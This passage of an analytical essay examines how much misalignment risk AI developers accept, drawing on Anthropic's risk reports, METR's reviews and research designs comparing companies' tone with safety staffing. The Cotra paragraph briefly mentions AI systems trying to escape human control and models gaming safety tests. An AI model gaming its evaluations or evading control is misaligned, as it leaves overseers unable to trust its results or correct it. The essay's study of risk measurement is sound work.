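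### How much risk Anthropic accepts

In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company kept developing and selling models. This shows that it accepts a "low" risk, but not that it has become more tolerant of danger, because its limit may have been at or above "low" all along.

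According to the same report, Anthropic did not plan to release a stronger system called Model 2. This may not have been a sign of restraint, because the company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release. Its staff were also using Model 2 heavily for coding and other work, so keeping it from customers removed only some of the risk.

METR, the independent evaluator, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. Its review of the February risk report found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic planned changes to the public version (METR, 2026). In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities and less to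 safeguards or training. If so, the risk will grow as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too, and a company would be wrong to treat a low risk as proof that its safety work is succeeding.

Another review concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic has set a threshold for this and committed to do more once its models pass it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

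Anthropic had changed the threshold itself. In February it replaced a test of whether a model could do all the work of a junior researcher with a more demanding one, whether it could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a further update to the threshold by August. There may be good technical reasons for each revision. But if a company both sets the threshold and judges whether it has been crossed, reading unclear evidence optimistically can lead it to accept more danger without changing its safety budget, and a study of spending would not detect this.

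These reviews are the closest anyone has come to Feynman's comparison of managers' and engineers' estimates at NASA, though METR and Anthropic differed far less than NASA's managers and engineers did. In both autumn reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusions and mainly disputed how well the evidence supported them. Anthropic's leaders sound the most worried of any developer's, so the reviews cannot show whether more hopeful companies interpret their own evidence more favorably.

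For METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their text but did neither. METR saw much more for a separate study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

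Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims an auditor could check. A model may also score well on a safety test because its training taught it to game the test. Until this changes, researchers who want to measure risk acceptance will have to rely on labels such as "low", which two companies could use for very different dangers.

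### Comparing a company with a control

To estimate the effect of a change in tone, researchers could compare one company before and after the change with a similar company whose leaders kept talking as they always had. This is the design that Shen and colleagues used for the Delaware court ruling. Suppose company A's leaders become more hopeful, and its safety staff then fall from 12 to 9 percent of technical staff. Over the same period, company B's share falls from 12 to 11 percent. The estimated effect is

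(9 − 12) − (11 − 12) = −2 percentage points

The method assumes that without the new tone, A's share would have followed the same path as B's.

Comparing two companies removes the effect of a shared shock only if the shock affects both to the same degree and doesn't change the control company's tone. Neither condition held in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had different incidents, paused different parts of their training for different lengths of time, and were at different stages of developing new models. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI then endorsed a slowdown within days of each other, so hardly any leading US developer's tone stayed the same.

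Rivals' reactions also distort the comparison. Sober talk might lead company A to raise its safety share by 2 points, and company B might then raise its own by 1.5 points to avoid losing researchers to A. Comparing the two would show an effect of only half a point, even though the talk caused both increases. If B instead cut its safety share to get ahead while A was being cautious, the comparison would overstate the effect on A.

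Better data would help with some of this. Each developer would need to report its safety staff and safety computing power every quarter, as shares of fixed totals and under one shared definition. Suppose researchers had these figures for one company that changed its tone and eight that did not, for four quarters before the change and four after. If each company's share varied randomly by about 1 percentage point from quarter to quarter, the effect would have to be about 2.1 points for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. That is about a third of the 6 percent of research computing power that Anthropic reported for safety in July, so the test would miss subtle effects.

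That calculation also assumes that researchers know how much the shares normally vary. More cautiously, they could test only whether the company that changed its tone had the largest fall of the nine. That would happen by luck 11 percent of the time (one in nine), so a single company could never meet the 5 percent threshold. If two companies changed their tone and seven did not, the probability that the two would have the largest falls by luck would be 1 in 36, or about 3 percent.

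Internal messages would help separate what executives say in public from what they believe. If a chief executive became more hopeful in interviews but kept sending staff the same worried memos, and the share of spending on safety held steady, that would suggest the public optimism had not reduced safety spending.

Changes of leadership offer the best chance of finding a shift in tone that the company's safety record did not cause. An illness or an unexpected retirement would be more useful than a dismissal, because a board that removes a chief executive over safety may be planning to change the budget anyway. A new leader still brings different beliefs and priorities as well as a different way of speaking. A share offering could better isolate the effect of talk, because US securities law restricts what a company may say publicly around the sale, so a leader may say less for reasons unrelated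 to danger. But the sale also brings in billions of dollars, some of which the company might spend on safety.
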